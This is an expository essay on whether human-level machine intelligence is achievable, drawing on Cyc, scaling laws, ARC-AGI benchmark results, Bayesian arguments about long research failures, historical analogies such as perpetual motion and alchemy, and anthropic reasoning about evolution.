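A third possibility is that producing human-level intelligence took an amount of computation that a planet could supply but a laboratory could not. Intractability describes how fast the computation needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, and evolution had to solve this problem at only one size. NP-hardness does not determine how much computation that size required.

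Evolution's task also differed from Ingenia's, because evolution worked only through differences in survival and reproduction, without records of human behaviour. Its success therefore doesn't show that learning from such records will work. But engineers can use both the records and whatever biologists discover about brains.

This also somewhat weakens the appeal to evolution. The fact that evolution produced human intelligence doesn't explain how its search succeeded. Anyone who expects people to succeed too has to assume that the features of the world that made evolution's success possible will also help engineers. This assumption is part of premise 3 in Shulman and Bostrom's argument.

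### What a proof would need

A valid proof would have to show that human behaviour itself is hard to learn, which would require a precise mathematical description of that behaviour, and nobody has one. If Landgrebe and Smith are right that nobody can model people mathematically, it is hard to see how anyone could complete the proof.

Human behaviour is varied, but it has too much structure to be treated as arbitrary. A record of people's chess moves, for instance, has to follow the rules of chess. Van Rooij and colleagues limit their proof to patterns that a fast program could generate, which would include human behaviour if human thinking is a fast computation. But those patterns also include a great deal that no person would do, such as behaviour that follows a cryptographic hash function, a formula that scrambles data quickly but that nobody can practically reverse.

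Van Rooij and colleagues also say that people with pen and paper can in principle carry out any computation. Somebody could therefore encrypt messages by hand, and no program could learn to predict the results without the secret key. However, another person without the key couldn't predict them either. If the records included the instructions and the written working, the program could learn to follow instructions, which is much easier than guessing a hidden rule from its results. Guerzhoy argues that a proof based on such cases would have to show that the unlearnable behaviour matters in its own right.

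Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that machines can learn human-level intelligence in a reasonable time. Experiments could still provide evidence either way. Researchers could make situations steadily longer and more complicated, and measure how much more data and computing a system needs to keep matching people. If van Rooij and colleagues are right about human behaviour, these requirements should grow exponentially under every method anyone tries, even methods with very different inductive biases.

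## The argument that only the methods were lacking

Many researchers think the only obstacle to general intelligence has been a lack of methods, and they explain this lack in two ways. One is that engineers spent decades trying to program intelligence by hand instead of letting a process find it, and that their computers were too slow for such a process anyway. The other is that particular ideas are still missing, as Deutsch believes. Both could be true. If engineers mainly lacked computing power, machines should keep gaining abilities as developers train larger systems on more data, but if an idea is missing, some abilities should stay poor however much developers spend.

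### Writing common sense down

The longest attempt to build intelligence by writing down what people know began in 1984, when the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd started Cyc, a store of common-sense facts attached to a program that draws conclusions from them. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, gives the examples that you have to be awake to eat, and that half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. Books seldom state such facts because readers already know them.

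Lenat wanted the facts entered by hand because he thought a program would need this knowledge before it could learn by reading. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", for example, a reader has to know something about police and demonstrators to see who "they" are. Lenat therefore thought people would have to type in about a million facts first. He expected Cyc to use them to learn more by itself from the mid-1990s.

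Almost every everyday fact has exceptions (you can't usually see a person's heart, but a surgeon can), so Lenat's team sorted the facts into contexts, treated most of them as true by default, and had the program weigh arguments for and against a conclusion. They also avoided writing up to a million rules like "surgeons are rarely masons" by writing a thousand like "surgeons are doctors", plus one rule that professions are normally separate.

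By 1995 the team had spent 100 person-years on Cyc and entered about a million facts, and Lenat had high hopes for the next ten years. In 2016 the company Lucid was selling the system, and Lenat spoke of its "doneness" in MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work*. Liu's *Cyc* puts the final total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and Liu finds no evidence of general intelligence. Cyc had grown to about thirty times the size at which Lenat expected it to start learning for itself.

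Lenat's reason for writing the rules by hand has turned out to be wrong, although a defender could say that thirty million rules were still too few. Language models can work out who "they" are in sentences like the one about the police, though nobody gave them rules about demonstrators. A program that has picked up a little about how people use words can learn slightly more from the next sentence, so it does not need all the knowledge at the start.

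### The bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton drew a general lesson from seventy years of AI research. Researchers kept building their own knowledge into programs, which helped at first and then held them back. General methods that improve with more computing eventually did better, because computing kept getting cheaper. Sutton named search and learning as the two main kinds. The lesson is bitter because researchers would like their own insight into a problem to matter more than it does.

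The clearest cases in *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) are board games. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. That approach fails in Go, which has far too many possible positions. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a leading Go champion in 2016 after learning from 160,000 human games and then playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and became stronger still. But it needed many millions of practice games, and a person playing two-hour games without sleep would take about 230 years to play one million.

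Language models apply the same approach to text. During training, a network reads a text of T tokens and tries to predict each one from those before it. Its average error is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose the text says that someone let go of an apple and it fell to the ground, and the network gave "ground" a probability of 0.1. That word contributes −ln 0.1, or about 2.3, to the sum. The training program then changes each of the network's internal numbers slightly, in whichever direction would have made the error smaller. Once many such changes have raised the probability to 0.5, the contribution is only 0.7. Cyc's staff had to enter the fact that apples fall. Here nobody enters it.

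In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI reported that this error falls smoothly as computing grows, roughly as L ∝ C^(−0.05), where L is the error and C is the amount of computing. Ten times the computing therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent. This gave companies a reason to pay for much larger models, although the formula predicts only the error, not which abilities a larger model will gain.

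Whether a trained network counts as human design depends on how much a designer has to understand. Developers specify the training, but nobody chooses the network's billions of internal numbers or can explain what most of them do. If designing a mind means knowing what each part is for, people have still not designed one, and Cyc is a fair example of an attempt that failed. But the developers did invent the learning procedure, whereas Turing's biologists, rearing a person from a skin cell, would only have used a genome that already worked. Nobody placed each connection in a human brain either. People would still have built general intelligence if they designed only the process that found its mechanism.

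Sutton, the best-known advocate of relying on computation, does not see language models as a triumph for his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he objected that they imitate what people have written instead of learning from their own experience, and that they do not keep learning while in use.

### What the critics say is missing

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, says that machines lack *world models*, internal models that predict what will happen next and what an action would change. He thinks text is a poor source for these. Predicting video one pixel at a time does not work well either, because much of the detail, such as how each leaf will move in the wind, is unpredictable. LeCun wants networks to predict a summary of the scene that leaves out such detail. In late 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta to start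 a company that would build systems that understand the physical world, have lasting memory, and can reason and plan.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wants AI systems to use explicit symbols. A rule such as "if x is a country, x has borders" applies to Andorra and to any country the reasoner has never heard of, because x can stand for anything. Lenat and Marcus argued in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023) that language models handle knowledge, reasoning and world models badly. ChatGPT had told them that Romeo kills himself at the end of the play, then that there was no way to know whether he dies during it. They proposed joining language models to a system like Cyc, in which people can inspect every step of an argument. Marcus was still making this case in 2025, when he pointed out that models that could recite the rules of chess still made illegal moves.

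François Chollet, an AI researcher who used to work at Google, puts learning from few examples first. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Much simplified, his measure is

intelligence ≈ difficulty of the new tasks mastered / (prior knowledge + experience)

A chess program that has played millions of games may be very skilled and still score poorly, because the bottom of the fraction is so large.

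Other critics emphasise learning that continues while a system is in use. Sublime says an AGI would need long-term memory, among other things, to avoid repeating its mistakes. Overmann (2026), in *Creating Intelligence*, argues that evolution gave brains the continuous learning and low energy use that current AI lacks, and proposes a network that learns by switching connections on and off. The proposal includes working code for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits, which are a long way from general intelligence.

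### New tasks from a few examples

Chollet published his definition with a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, which consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of "before" and "after" grids and has to work out the rule that connects them. In a simple case, the rule might be to fill every hollow shape with red. The solver then receives a new "before" grid and has to produce the "after" grid with every square correct. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising earlier answers should not help.

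| Version | Released | What the solver has to do | Early scores of leading AI models | Best score by November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Find a grid puzzle's rule from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | The same, with rules that are harder to combine | Single digits | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Win unfamiliar games without instructions | 0.5% | 100% |

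The latest scores come from *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests. The early ARC-AGI-3 score comes from R&D World. People are good at these tasks but far from perfect. In a 2024 study at New York University, the average participant solved about 64 per cent of the harder public puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. For ARC-AGI-2, the designers kept only puzzles that at least two people had solved within two attempts.

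The results for ARC-AGI-1 are good evidence that larger models alone were not enough. Between GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-4o in 2024, developers greatly increased the scale of training, but the score rose only from 0 to 5 per cent. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 76 per cent. OpenAI had trained it by trial and reward to reason at length before answering. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* concluded that "architecture is everything" and that no amount of extra computing would have got GPT-4 to that score. But the new method also needed a lot of computing. Even in its cheaper mode, o3 cost $27 a puzzle, compared with about $5 for a person.

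The next gains came from methods that repeatedly revise an answer. A program proposes a rule, checks it against the examples and uses the errors to improve it. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, call this a refinement loop and describe it as the main theme of that year's contest. The best entry that year scored 24 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 at about 20 cents a puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the best entry a year later scored 91.25 per cent. Contest entries have to run offline on limited hardware, so their makers could not simply buy more computing power. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, attributes a score of 87 per cent to many complementary choices in design and training rather than to one decisive component.

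The gap that Chollet identified has therefore narrowed greatly, because new ideas let models make good use of more computing. This partly supports both sides, since the ideas were forms of search and learning, as Sutton recommended, but people still had to come up with them.

### Games without instructions

In ARC-AGI-3 the player gets no examples and has to try actions to find out what they do and what counts as winning. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with a human baseline. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline at the median number of actions among those who completed each level. The games are not trivial for people. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, nine of thirteen people finished a maze game with guards, but only two of twelve finished another game.

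GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 62.7 per cent with the standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the game, and 99.9 per cent with another. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The other also preserves its earlier reasoning and condenses long records. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with those features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with the extra features and 70.3 per cent without them, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent.

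Better memory clearly contributed to Astra's score, but so did the better model. Constantin (2026) therefore goes too far in crediting the software alone in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, published two months before Astra's release, reports that the same kind of memory raised an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent on the public games. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester had scored 48 per cent on them.

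People are still much cheaper than Astra. Its two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, while human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted. ARC Prize estimates that electricity equal to the energy the brain uses would cost less than a tenth of a cent a game. It also cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life, and does not consider Astra an AGI. It plans to release the next version of the benchmark in early 2027, which will test whether systems can invent new ideas.

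### Symbols and world models

Astra built a world model out of explicit symbols as it played, which bears directly on what LeCun and Marcus say is missing. It wrote notes in a compact algebra of its own, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves to make in which order. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a program to find routes through the maze with guards, added rules for combat, and then modelled the moving patrols. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened.

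So in small, rule-governed worlds, both gaps have largely closed. Marcus can fairly say that the solution is the hybrid he wanted, a neural network using symbolic programs. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, offers some support for this. Their program, which contains no neural network, scored 13 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 for a tiny fraction of a cent per puzzle. Combined with the neural system that had won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.5 per cent. But the network learned through training to write its own symbolic programs when it needs them, without people having to supply thirty million rules as they did for Lenat.

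The physical world that LeCun has in mind is much messier. Meta's V-JEPA 2 (2025), built on his idea of predicting a summary of a scene, learned from more than a million hours of video and then 62 hours of recordings from robot arms. Robots using it could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the recordings. This progress came from a new idea as well as from scale, but moving objects around a table is only a small part of what a toddler can do.

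### How many words it takes

Success on ARC-AGI shows that a trained model can pick up a new task quickly, but not that it needed little experience overall, and Chollet's fraction counts both. A child hears fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3, a language model from 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, which is more than 100,000 times as many.

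The BabyLM Challenge is a contest to train the best language model on at most 100 million words, with a smaller category limited to 10 million. One of its tests presents pairs of sentences such as "the dogs bark" and "the dogs barks" and checks whether the model assigns the grammatical one a higher probability. In the first contest, in 2023, the winning models did better on the organisers' tests than some models trained on trillions of words. In 2024 the best entry was trained both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. New ideas may not explain all of this success under the text limit, because the organisers also found that scores rose strongly with the amount of computing used. Many entrants had trained their models on the same text over and over, which is not how children learn, and for 2025 the organisers set a limit of ten passes through the text.

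A machine seems able to learn most of a language's grammar from about as many words as a child hears. But a 13-year-old has also learned to argue, plan and do mathematics, and no BabyLM model comes close to that. Results on grid puzzles are similar. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only the puzzles. It scored 44 per cent on ARC-AGI-1 but only 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2.

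LeCun objects to counting words at all, because children also see. By his estimate, a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, during which the optic nerves have carried about 2 million bytes a second:

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

That is about as much data as the largest collections of training text contain. The comparison is generous to machines, since most of what the eye sends is repetitive and blind children learn to talk and reason well. BabyLM also had a category in which models could learn from pictures as well as words, and in 2024 no entry beat the organisers' baseline. Children may start with useful structure from evolution, which would make the comparison of words less fair to machines. But of all the alleged gaps, the one in the data needed to reach broad competence has narrowed least, and developers have mostly compensated by using more data.

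### Learning that continues in use

Developers could keep training a language model on each day's experience after they release it. But a network stores everything it has learned in the same numbers, so changing them to add something new tends to damage what it learned earlier. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting* and have studied it since the 1980s. People forget too, but learning a new card game harms their skill at an old one far less.

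Engineers have worked around the problem without changing the network. Frieder's system keeps its internal numbers fixed while it plays ARC-AGI-3, but it writes files listing the rules it has confirmed, the ideas it has ruled out and programs it can reuse. It reads these files later, when the original moves no longer fit in its working memory. Broadly similar memory features helped Astra by keeping a record of its earlier reasoning available.

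Keeping notes has narrowed the gap for tasks lasting hours, and the improvement came more from clever engineering than from scale. For a system that has to work for years, notes have two weaknesses: the relevant one gets harder to find as they accumulate, and some skills are hard to put into words. A doctor who has seen thousands of X-rays notices things that no written instructions would teach a beginner to see. A model could acquire that kind of skill on the job only if its network kept learning.

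## What a record of failure can show

Decades of failure to solve a problem such as catastrophic forgetting can be evidence that nobody can solve it. The strength of that evidence depends on how likely researchers were to succeed if weak methods were their only obstacle.

### Working out the odds

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. Suppose someone starts at even odds between a barrier (in principle or in practice) and weak methods, then watches engineers fail for five decades. If there is a barrier, failure was certain. If the methods were merely weak, engineers had some chance p of succeeding in each decade, so the chance of five failures in a row was (1 − p)⁵. Belief in a barrier should then be

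P(barrier | failure) = ½ / (½ + ½(1 − p)⁵) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)⁵)

If p was 10 per cent, (1 − p)⁵ is about 0.59, and 1/1.59 is about 63 per cent.

| Chance of success per decade if there is no barrier | Chance of five failures anyway | Belief in a barrier afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 51% |
| 10% | 59% | 63% |
| 30% | 17% | 86% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |

Failure is informative only when success was likely. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Econlib, gives the example of gaps in the fossil record. Fossils form so rarely that the lack of one is only weak evidence that an animal never existed.

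Nobody knows p, and each failure is also a reason to lower one's estimate of it. Davidson (2021) does this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. If the estimated chance of success in the first year is 1 in N, it falls to 1 in (N + n) after n years of failure. Davidson starts with a 20 per cent probability that AGI is impossible and counts 64 years of failure, from 1956 to 2020. That probability rises to 21 per cent if the first-year chance was 1 in 1,000, 29 per cent if it was 1 in 100, and 67 per cent if it was 1 in 10. If the chance were fixed at 1 in 10 throughout, the same record would raise the probability above 99 per cent. It rises less when the estimate can be revised, because the failures may then mean only that the problem is harder than it looked.

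Davidson favours a first-year chance of success between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. One reason is that higher figures would make the record of failure implausibly strong evidence of impossibility. That reason doesn't help here, because the strength of that evidence is the point at issue. A better reason is that ambitious research often takes a long time. Davidson lists eleven such efforts that succeeded, and they took a median of 75 years.

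The same record of failure should make someone who expected quick success revise their view much more than someone who expected a long wait, however one divides the years into trials. The exact percentages deserve little trust, though. A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a guide to the method, objects that it makes no sense to give a "first trial" a probability.

### How likely early AI was to succeed

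In the field's first decades p was probably tiny, because computers were so slow. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina seems to process about ten images a second, each of a million points, and a robot vision program needs about 100 instructions per point to detect edges and movement. That comes to a billion instructions a second for the retina. The whole brain is about 100,000 times as large, so Moravec estimated its power at 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

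For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. He concluded that, with the right software, 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain, and he found figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ plausible.

From 1960 to 1990, the typical AI program ran at about a million instructions a second. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) calls this period "the long stall". Computing power became much cheaper, but researchers' budgets shrank just as fast, from $10 million for a machine in the mid-1960s to $10,000 for a workstation in the late 1980s. At a million instructions a second, a computer would need about three years to do what Moravec estimates a brain does in one second.

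Learning widens the gap further. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that took about 10¹⁹ operations to train. A computer from the long stall would have needed about 300,000 years to do the same training, so researchers in 1975 could not have used today's methods even with instructions.

These estimates describe how much computing would be enough, and less might also work. The failure is stronger evidence of a barrier for anyone who thinks, as McCarthy probably did, that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough. For everyone else, most of the early decades add little evidence. If p was 1 per cent in each of the first four decades and 30 per cent in the fifth, belief in a barrier rises from 50 to about 60 per cent, instead of to 86.

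Davidson also considers counting from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable. With that start date and a 1 in 10 chance of success in the first year, the probability assigned to AGI being impossible reaches about 45 per cent by 2020 instead of 67 per cent.

### An early verdict

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus concluded from less than ten years of disappointing results that "the boundary is near". Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In 1960 the chess program that Simon had helped to write lost to a ten-year-old novice. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, with little success.

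Dreyfus was right to reject Simon's forecast. But an overconfident forecast is a poor guide to p, so its failure is better evidence about the forecaster than about the limits of computers. Dreyfus also had a theory of the limit, which was that people rely on a vague background awareness, a tolerance of ambiguity and a sense of what is essential, and that nobody could program these into a digital computer. He concluded that digital computers working alone could not understand ordinary language, guess riddles, or play chess or Go.

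Digital computers have since beaten champions at both games, and they converse fluently. Dreyfus was partly right about methods. He noted that people usually learn such skills from examples rather than rules, and language models also learn from examples. But he mistook the limits of hand-written rules for limits of the digital computer.

Hubert Dreyfus compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose early success in distilling mercury encouraged them to spend centuries trying to make gold. He acknowledged that physicists eventually did make gold from lead.

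### How other failures ended

| Goal | Outcome | What settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetual motion | Impossible | Law of conservation of energy (1847) |
| Squaring the circle with ruler and compass | Impossible | Lindemann's proof about π (1882) |
| Turning other metals into gold | Impossible by chemistry, possible by nuclear reactions | Gold made from mercury (1941) |
| Making urea | Possible | Wöhler's synthesis (1828) |
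| Fixing nitrogen | Possible | Haber's demonstration (1909), first large factory (1913) |
| Powered flight | Possible | The Wright brothers (1903) |
| A self-reproducing machine | Still open | Theory only (late 1940s) |

In 1775 the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris stopped examining designs for perpetual motion machines and attempts to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Jacob (2005), in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, reports that the Academy had received more than 300 papers on the circle since 1686. The last came from a duke's valet who believed that the square root of a number was an eighth of it. Three hundred attempts like that are almost worthless as evidence that the problem is impossible, because they would have failed even if it had a solution. The failure of the best geometers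 since antiquity was much better evidence, and the rules had always limited them to the same two tools. A century later, Ferdinand Lindemann proved that the construction is impossible. A ruler and compass can produce only lengths that solve certain equations with whole-number coefficients, and he showed that π solves no such equation.

Physics explained why attempts at perpetual motion had failed. *On the Conservation of Force*, a paper Hermann von Helmholtz read in Berlin in July 1847, set out the principle that energy changes form but never appears from nothing. A machine that did work forever without a supply of energy would violate this principle. According to the historians Bowler and Morus (2020), Helmholtz saw interest in perpetual motion as one of the things that led to the law. The law added to the record of failure because it also had evidence that didn't come from failed machines.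 James Joule churned water with paddle wheels to measure how much heat a given amount of work produces, and *The Discovery of Energy Conservation* notes that he got the same number Julius Robert Mayer had deduced from experiments on gases.

The alchemists did face a barrier, but only to chemical methods. The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element it is, and chemical reactions do not change that number. Turning lead into gold means removing three of lead's 82 protons. CERN's *ALICE detects the conversion of lead into gold at the LHC* (2025) describes how lead nuclei that narrowly miss each other at high energy can lose protons and briefly become gold. Centuries of failure were good evidence that chemistry could not make gold from lead, but very little evidence about whether a particle accelerator could.

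Organisms made urea, fixed nitrogen and flew long before people did. In the early nineteenth century, many chemists thought that only living things could make compounds such as urea, which animals excrete in urine. Friedrich Wöhler made urea in 1828 while trying to prepare a different substance. The supposed barrier was not based on any law or on a long record of serious attempts that had failed.

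Plants need nitrogen but cannot use it as it occurs in air. Some bacteria convert it to ammonia at ordinary temperatures. Fritz Haber did so with a catalyst, high pressure and temperatures of several hundred degrees. Chemists at BASF then ran thousands of tests to find a catalyst cheap enough for a factory. Their process makes the same product as the bacteria by a very different route, and it still uses far higher temperatures and pressures.

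In October 1903 a *New York Times* editorial suggested that a working flying machine could be one to ten million years away, reasoning from how long birds might have taken to evolve wings. The Wright brothers flew about ten weeks later. They had learned to control an aircraft by experimenting with gliders, and petrol engines had recently become light enough to produce about as much power for their weight as a bird's flight muscles. Earlier designers lacked such an engine, just as early AI researchers lacked fast computers.

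Self-reproduction differs from the other cases because the theory is complete but the machine does not exist. In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann worked out that a self-reproducing machine needs a constructor, which builds whatever a coded description specifies, and a copier. The constructor builds a second machine from the first machine's description, and the copier gives the new machine a copy of that description. Cells also both copy their DNA and build from it. Nobody has built a free-standing machine that makes a complete copy of itself from raw materials. Some 3D printers can make many of their own plastic parts, but people have to supply the motors and electronics and assemble the printer. Few engineers have seriously attempted the whole task, so almost eighty years without success is weaker evidence of a barrier than it sounds.

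### Signs of a real barrier

The best sign of a barrier is a law that has support apart from the failures it explains, as conservation of energy does. There is no comparable law against machine intelligence, since neither Gödel's theorem nor the Ingenia theorem rules it out.

Another sign of a barrier is that extra resources don't reduce the failure. Better bearings let a wheel spin for longer, but they never let it do work without a source of energy. AI, by contrast, has improved with more computing power. Moravec reports that good programs for reading printed text began to appear when widely available computers reached 10 million instructions a second in the late 1980s. At 100 million, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. Dreyfus would reply that someone climbing a tree to reach the moon also makes steady progress until they reach the top. That is a fair objection to counting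 faster chess programs as progress towards general intelligence. It is weaker when the gains are in the disputed ability, such as working out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

Anyone who believes in a barrier should also be able to say in advance which tasks it rules out, just as physicists can use conservation of energy to rule out a perpetual motion machine before anyone builds it. Dreyfus deserves credit for naming his tasks, because that made it possible for later machines to prove him wrong. Critics accuse AI sceptics of deciding only afterwards which tasks needed real intelligence, and someone who does that can make a barrier fit any record.

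### Choosing cases with hindsight

We know how all but one of these stories ended, and a different selection could have suggested a different lesson. Stars, for example, have run on nuclear fusion for billions of years, and physicists have been trying to generate power from it since the 1950s, but there is still no commercial fusion power station. A star's gravity holds its fuel together, and no reactor can use that method. Evolution may also have had advantages that engineers cannot reproduce. Davidson acknowledges a similar bias in the list of eleven research efforts, since people remember the fields that succeeded.

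We therefore cannot infer from these cases what proportion of long failures end in success. Less selective data exist for mathematics. The research group AI Impacts, which Davidson cites, studied notable conjectures that it had not picked for their difficulty, and found that an open conjecture had about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year. At that rate, more than half would still be open after a century. Davidson doubts that proving a conjecture is much like building an AGI, but the figure suggests that a hundred years of failure can be ordinary.

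Hindsight is less likely to distort the signs of a barrier than the proportion, because each sign also follows from Bayes' rule. A well-supported law makes a barrier more likely before anyone counts the failures. p is higher when people have resources that ought to help, so continued failure is then stronger evidence of a barrier. Naming the forbidden tasks in advance prevents people from choosing their evidence afterwards. The Academy reached the right verdict on both problems in 1775, before the energy law or Lindemann's proof existed.

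Davidson suggests a fairer test: collecting technologies that seemed wildly ambitious when predicted between about 1850 and 1920, and counting how many were built. Open cases could also test the criteria. By these criteria, a self-reproducing machine faces only a gap in methods, since von Neumann showed how one could work and no known law forbids it. If a large, well-funded effort to build one made no progress over several decades, that would be a reason to trust the criteria less.

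## How hard intelligence was for evolution to find

Evolution may have benefited from luck, which engineers cannot copy. If human intelligence was an extraordinary fluke, the fact that it evolved is poor evidence that anyone can produce it on purpose.

Shulman and Bostrom compare two possibilities. In one, most planets with life eventually produce human-level intelligence. In the other, workable designs for a mind are so rare that evolution finds one on only 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ such planets. Either way, because of an observation selection effect, everyone who asks how hard it was for intelligence to evolve will find that it evolved on their own planet.

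The observable universe contains only about 10²⁴ stars, so at odds of 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ we would not expect to find anyone in it. The second possibility therefore requires a universe vastly larger than the part we can see. The universe may be that large. In some cosmological theories it is infinite, and even events this rare then happen somewhere.

This selection effect does not hide the difficulty of every trait. In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, a set of slides for a talk, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar, which bats and dolphins use to find their way. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live in a world without it, and we would still be here to notice its absence. Its presence is therefore evidence that sonar is not very hard to evolve.

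### Ten rooms or a thousand

Philosophers disagree about whether our own existence is evidence too. Shulman and Bostrom explain the dispute with a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, each alone in a room, with the rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates 1,000 people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. How likely is it that the coin landed heads?

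According to the *Self-Sampling Assumption* (SSA), you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who actually exist. Before you see your room number, heads and tails are equally likely. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, but after tails only 1 per cent of people are. So

P(heads | first ten rooms) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101

or about 99 per cent.

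The *Self-Indication Assumption* (SIA) adds that, because you exist, you should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Tails would create 100 times as many people, so before you see your room number you should consider tails 100 times as likely as heads. Finding yourself in the first ten rooms then favours heads by 100 to 1, so the two effects cancel.

| Assumption | Probability of heads before seeing the room number | Probability of heads after finding it is 1 to 10 |
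|---|---|---|
| SSA alone | 50% | 99% |
| SSA with SIA | 1% | 50% |

The reasoning in the coin example also applies to the difficulty of evolving intelligence. Under SSA, if you treat yourself as a random pick from all evolved intelligent beings, you learn nothing about that difficulty from your own existence, since all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under SIA, someone who began by thinking easy and hard evolution equally likely should now think easy evolution 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely, because it would produce 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many observers like us. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if all the other evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more likely, someone who accepts SIA should be willing to bet ten billion dollars against a cent that evolution was not that hard.

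That confidence is suspicious because almost none of it comes from biology. The same reasoning would make us certain that the universe contains infinitely many observers like us, if we started out giving that idea any chance at all. *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues, 2021) adds that SIA would make it hard to reject even a theory on which every planet has a vast number of copies on "other planes". Philosophers call this the Presumptuous Philosopher problem, because such reasoning would let a philosopher settle questions in physics without doing an experiment.

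Even SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. Ours took about 4.5 billion years to appear, and we see no sign of aliens. If intelligence arose quickly and almost everywhere, few observers would find themselves in this position. SIA may therefore favour moderate difficulty, with odds nowhere near as low as 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

SSA has a different weakness: somebody has to decide whom to count as a fellow observer. If you count only people in the first ten rooms, you learn nothing from finding yourself there, and heads stays at 50 per cent. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, argue that this choice makes no real difference as long as the group is large enough. They multiply the chance that someone exactly like you exists by the chance of being that person out of everyone who exists. A larger population raises the first and lowers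 the second, so their method doesn't automatically favour a crowded universe. This seems more reasonable than letting SIA overrule all other evidence, but it means we have to look at what happened on Earth.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Any intelligent species must have ancestors that passed through every stage needed to produce it, but other branches of the family tree need not have produced clever species too. The selection effect therefore does not explain convergent evolution, in which similar abilities evolve independently on several branches.

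Octopuses, which Moravec used as an example, last shared an ancestor with people at least 560 million years ago. That ancestor was a tiny worm-like animal, but octopuses have since evolved good memories, visual communication and the use of tools. Our last common ancestor with crows lived about 300 million years ago. A crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook without training and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools, have some sense of number and can recognise themselves in a mirror.

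So once animals had nervous systems, learning, memory and tool use were probably not extraordinarily hard to evolve. That rules out many of the ways human intelligence could have been a fluke, but Shulman and Bostrom describe several that remain. An octopus brain may work in a way that evolution could never have extended to human level, just as nobody can turn a chess program into a general intelligence by improving its chess. Octopuses, crows and people also all inherited nerve cells, which seem to have evolved only once. If nerve cells were a fluke, or if the first nervous systems happened to be a kind that could evolve into large brains, they all benefited from the same luck.

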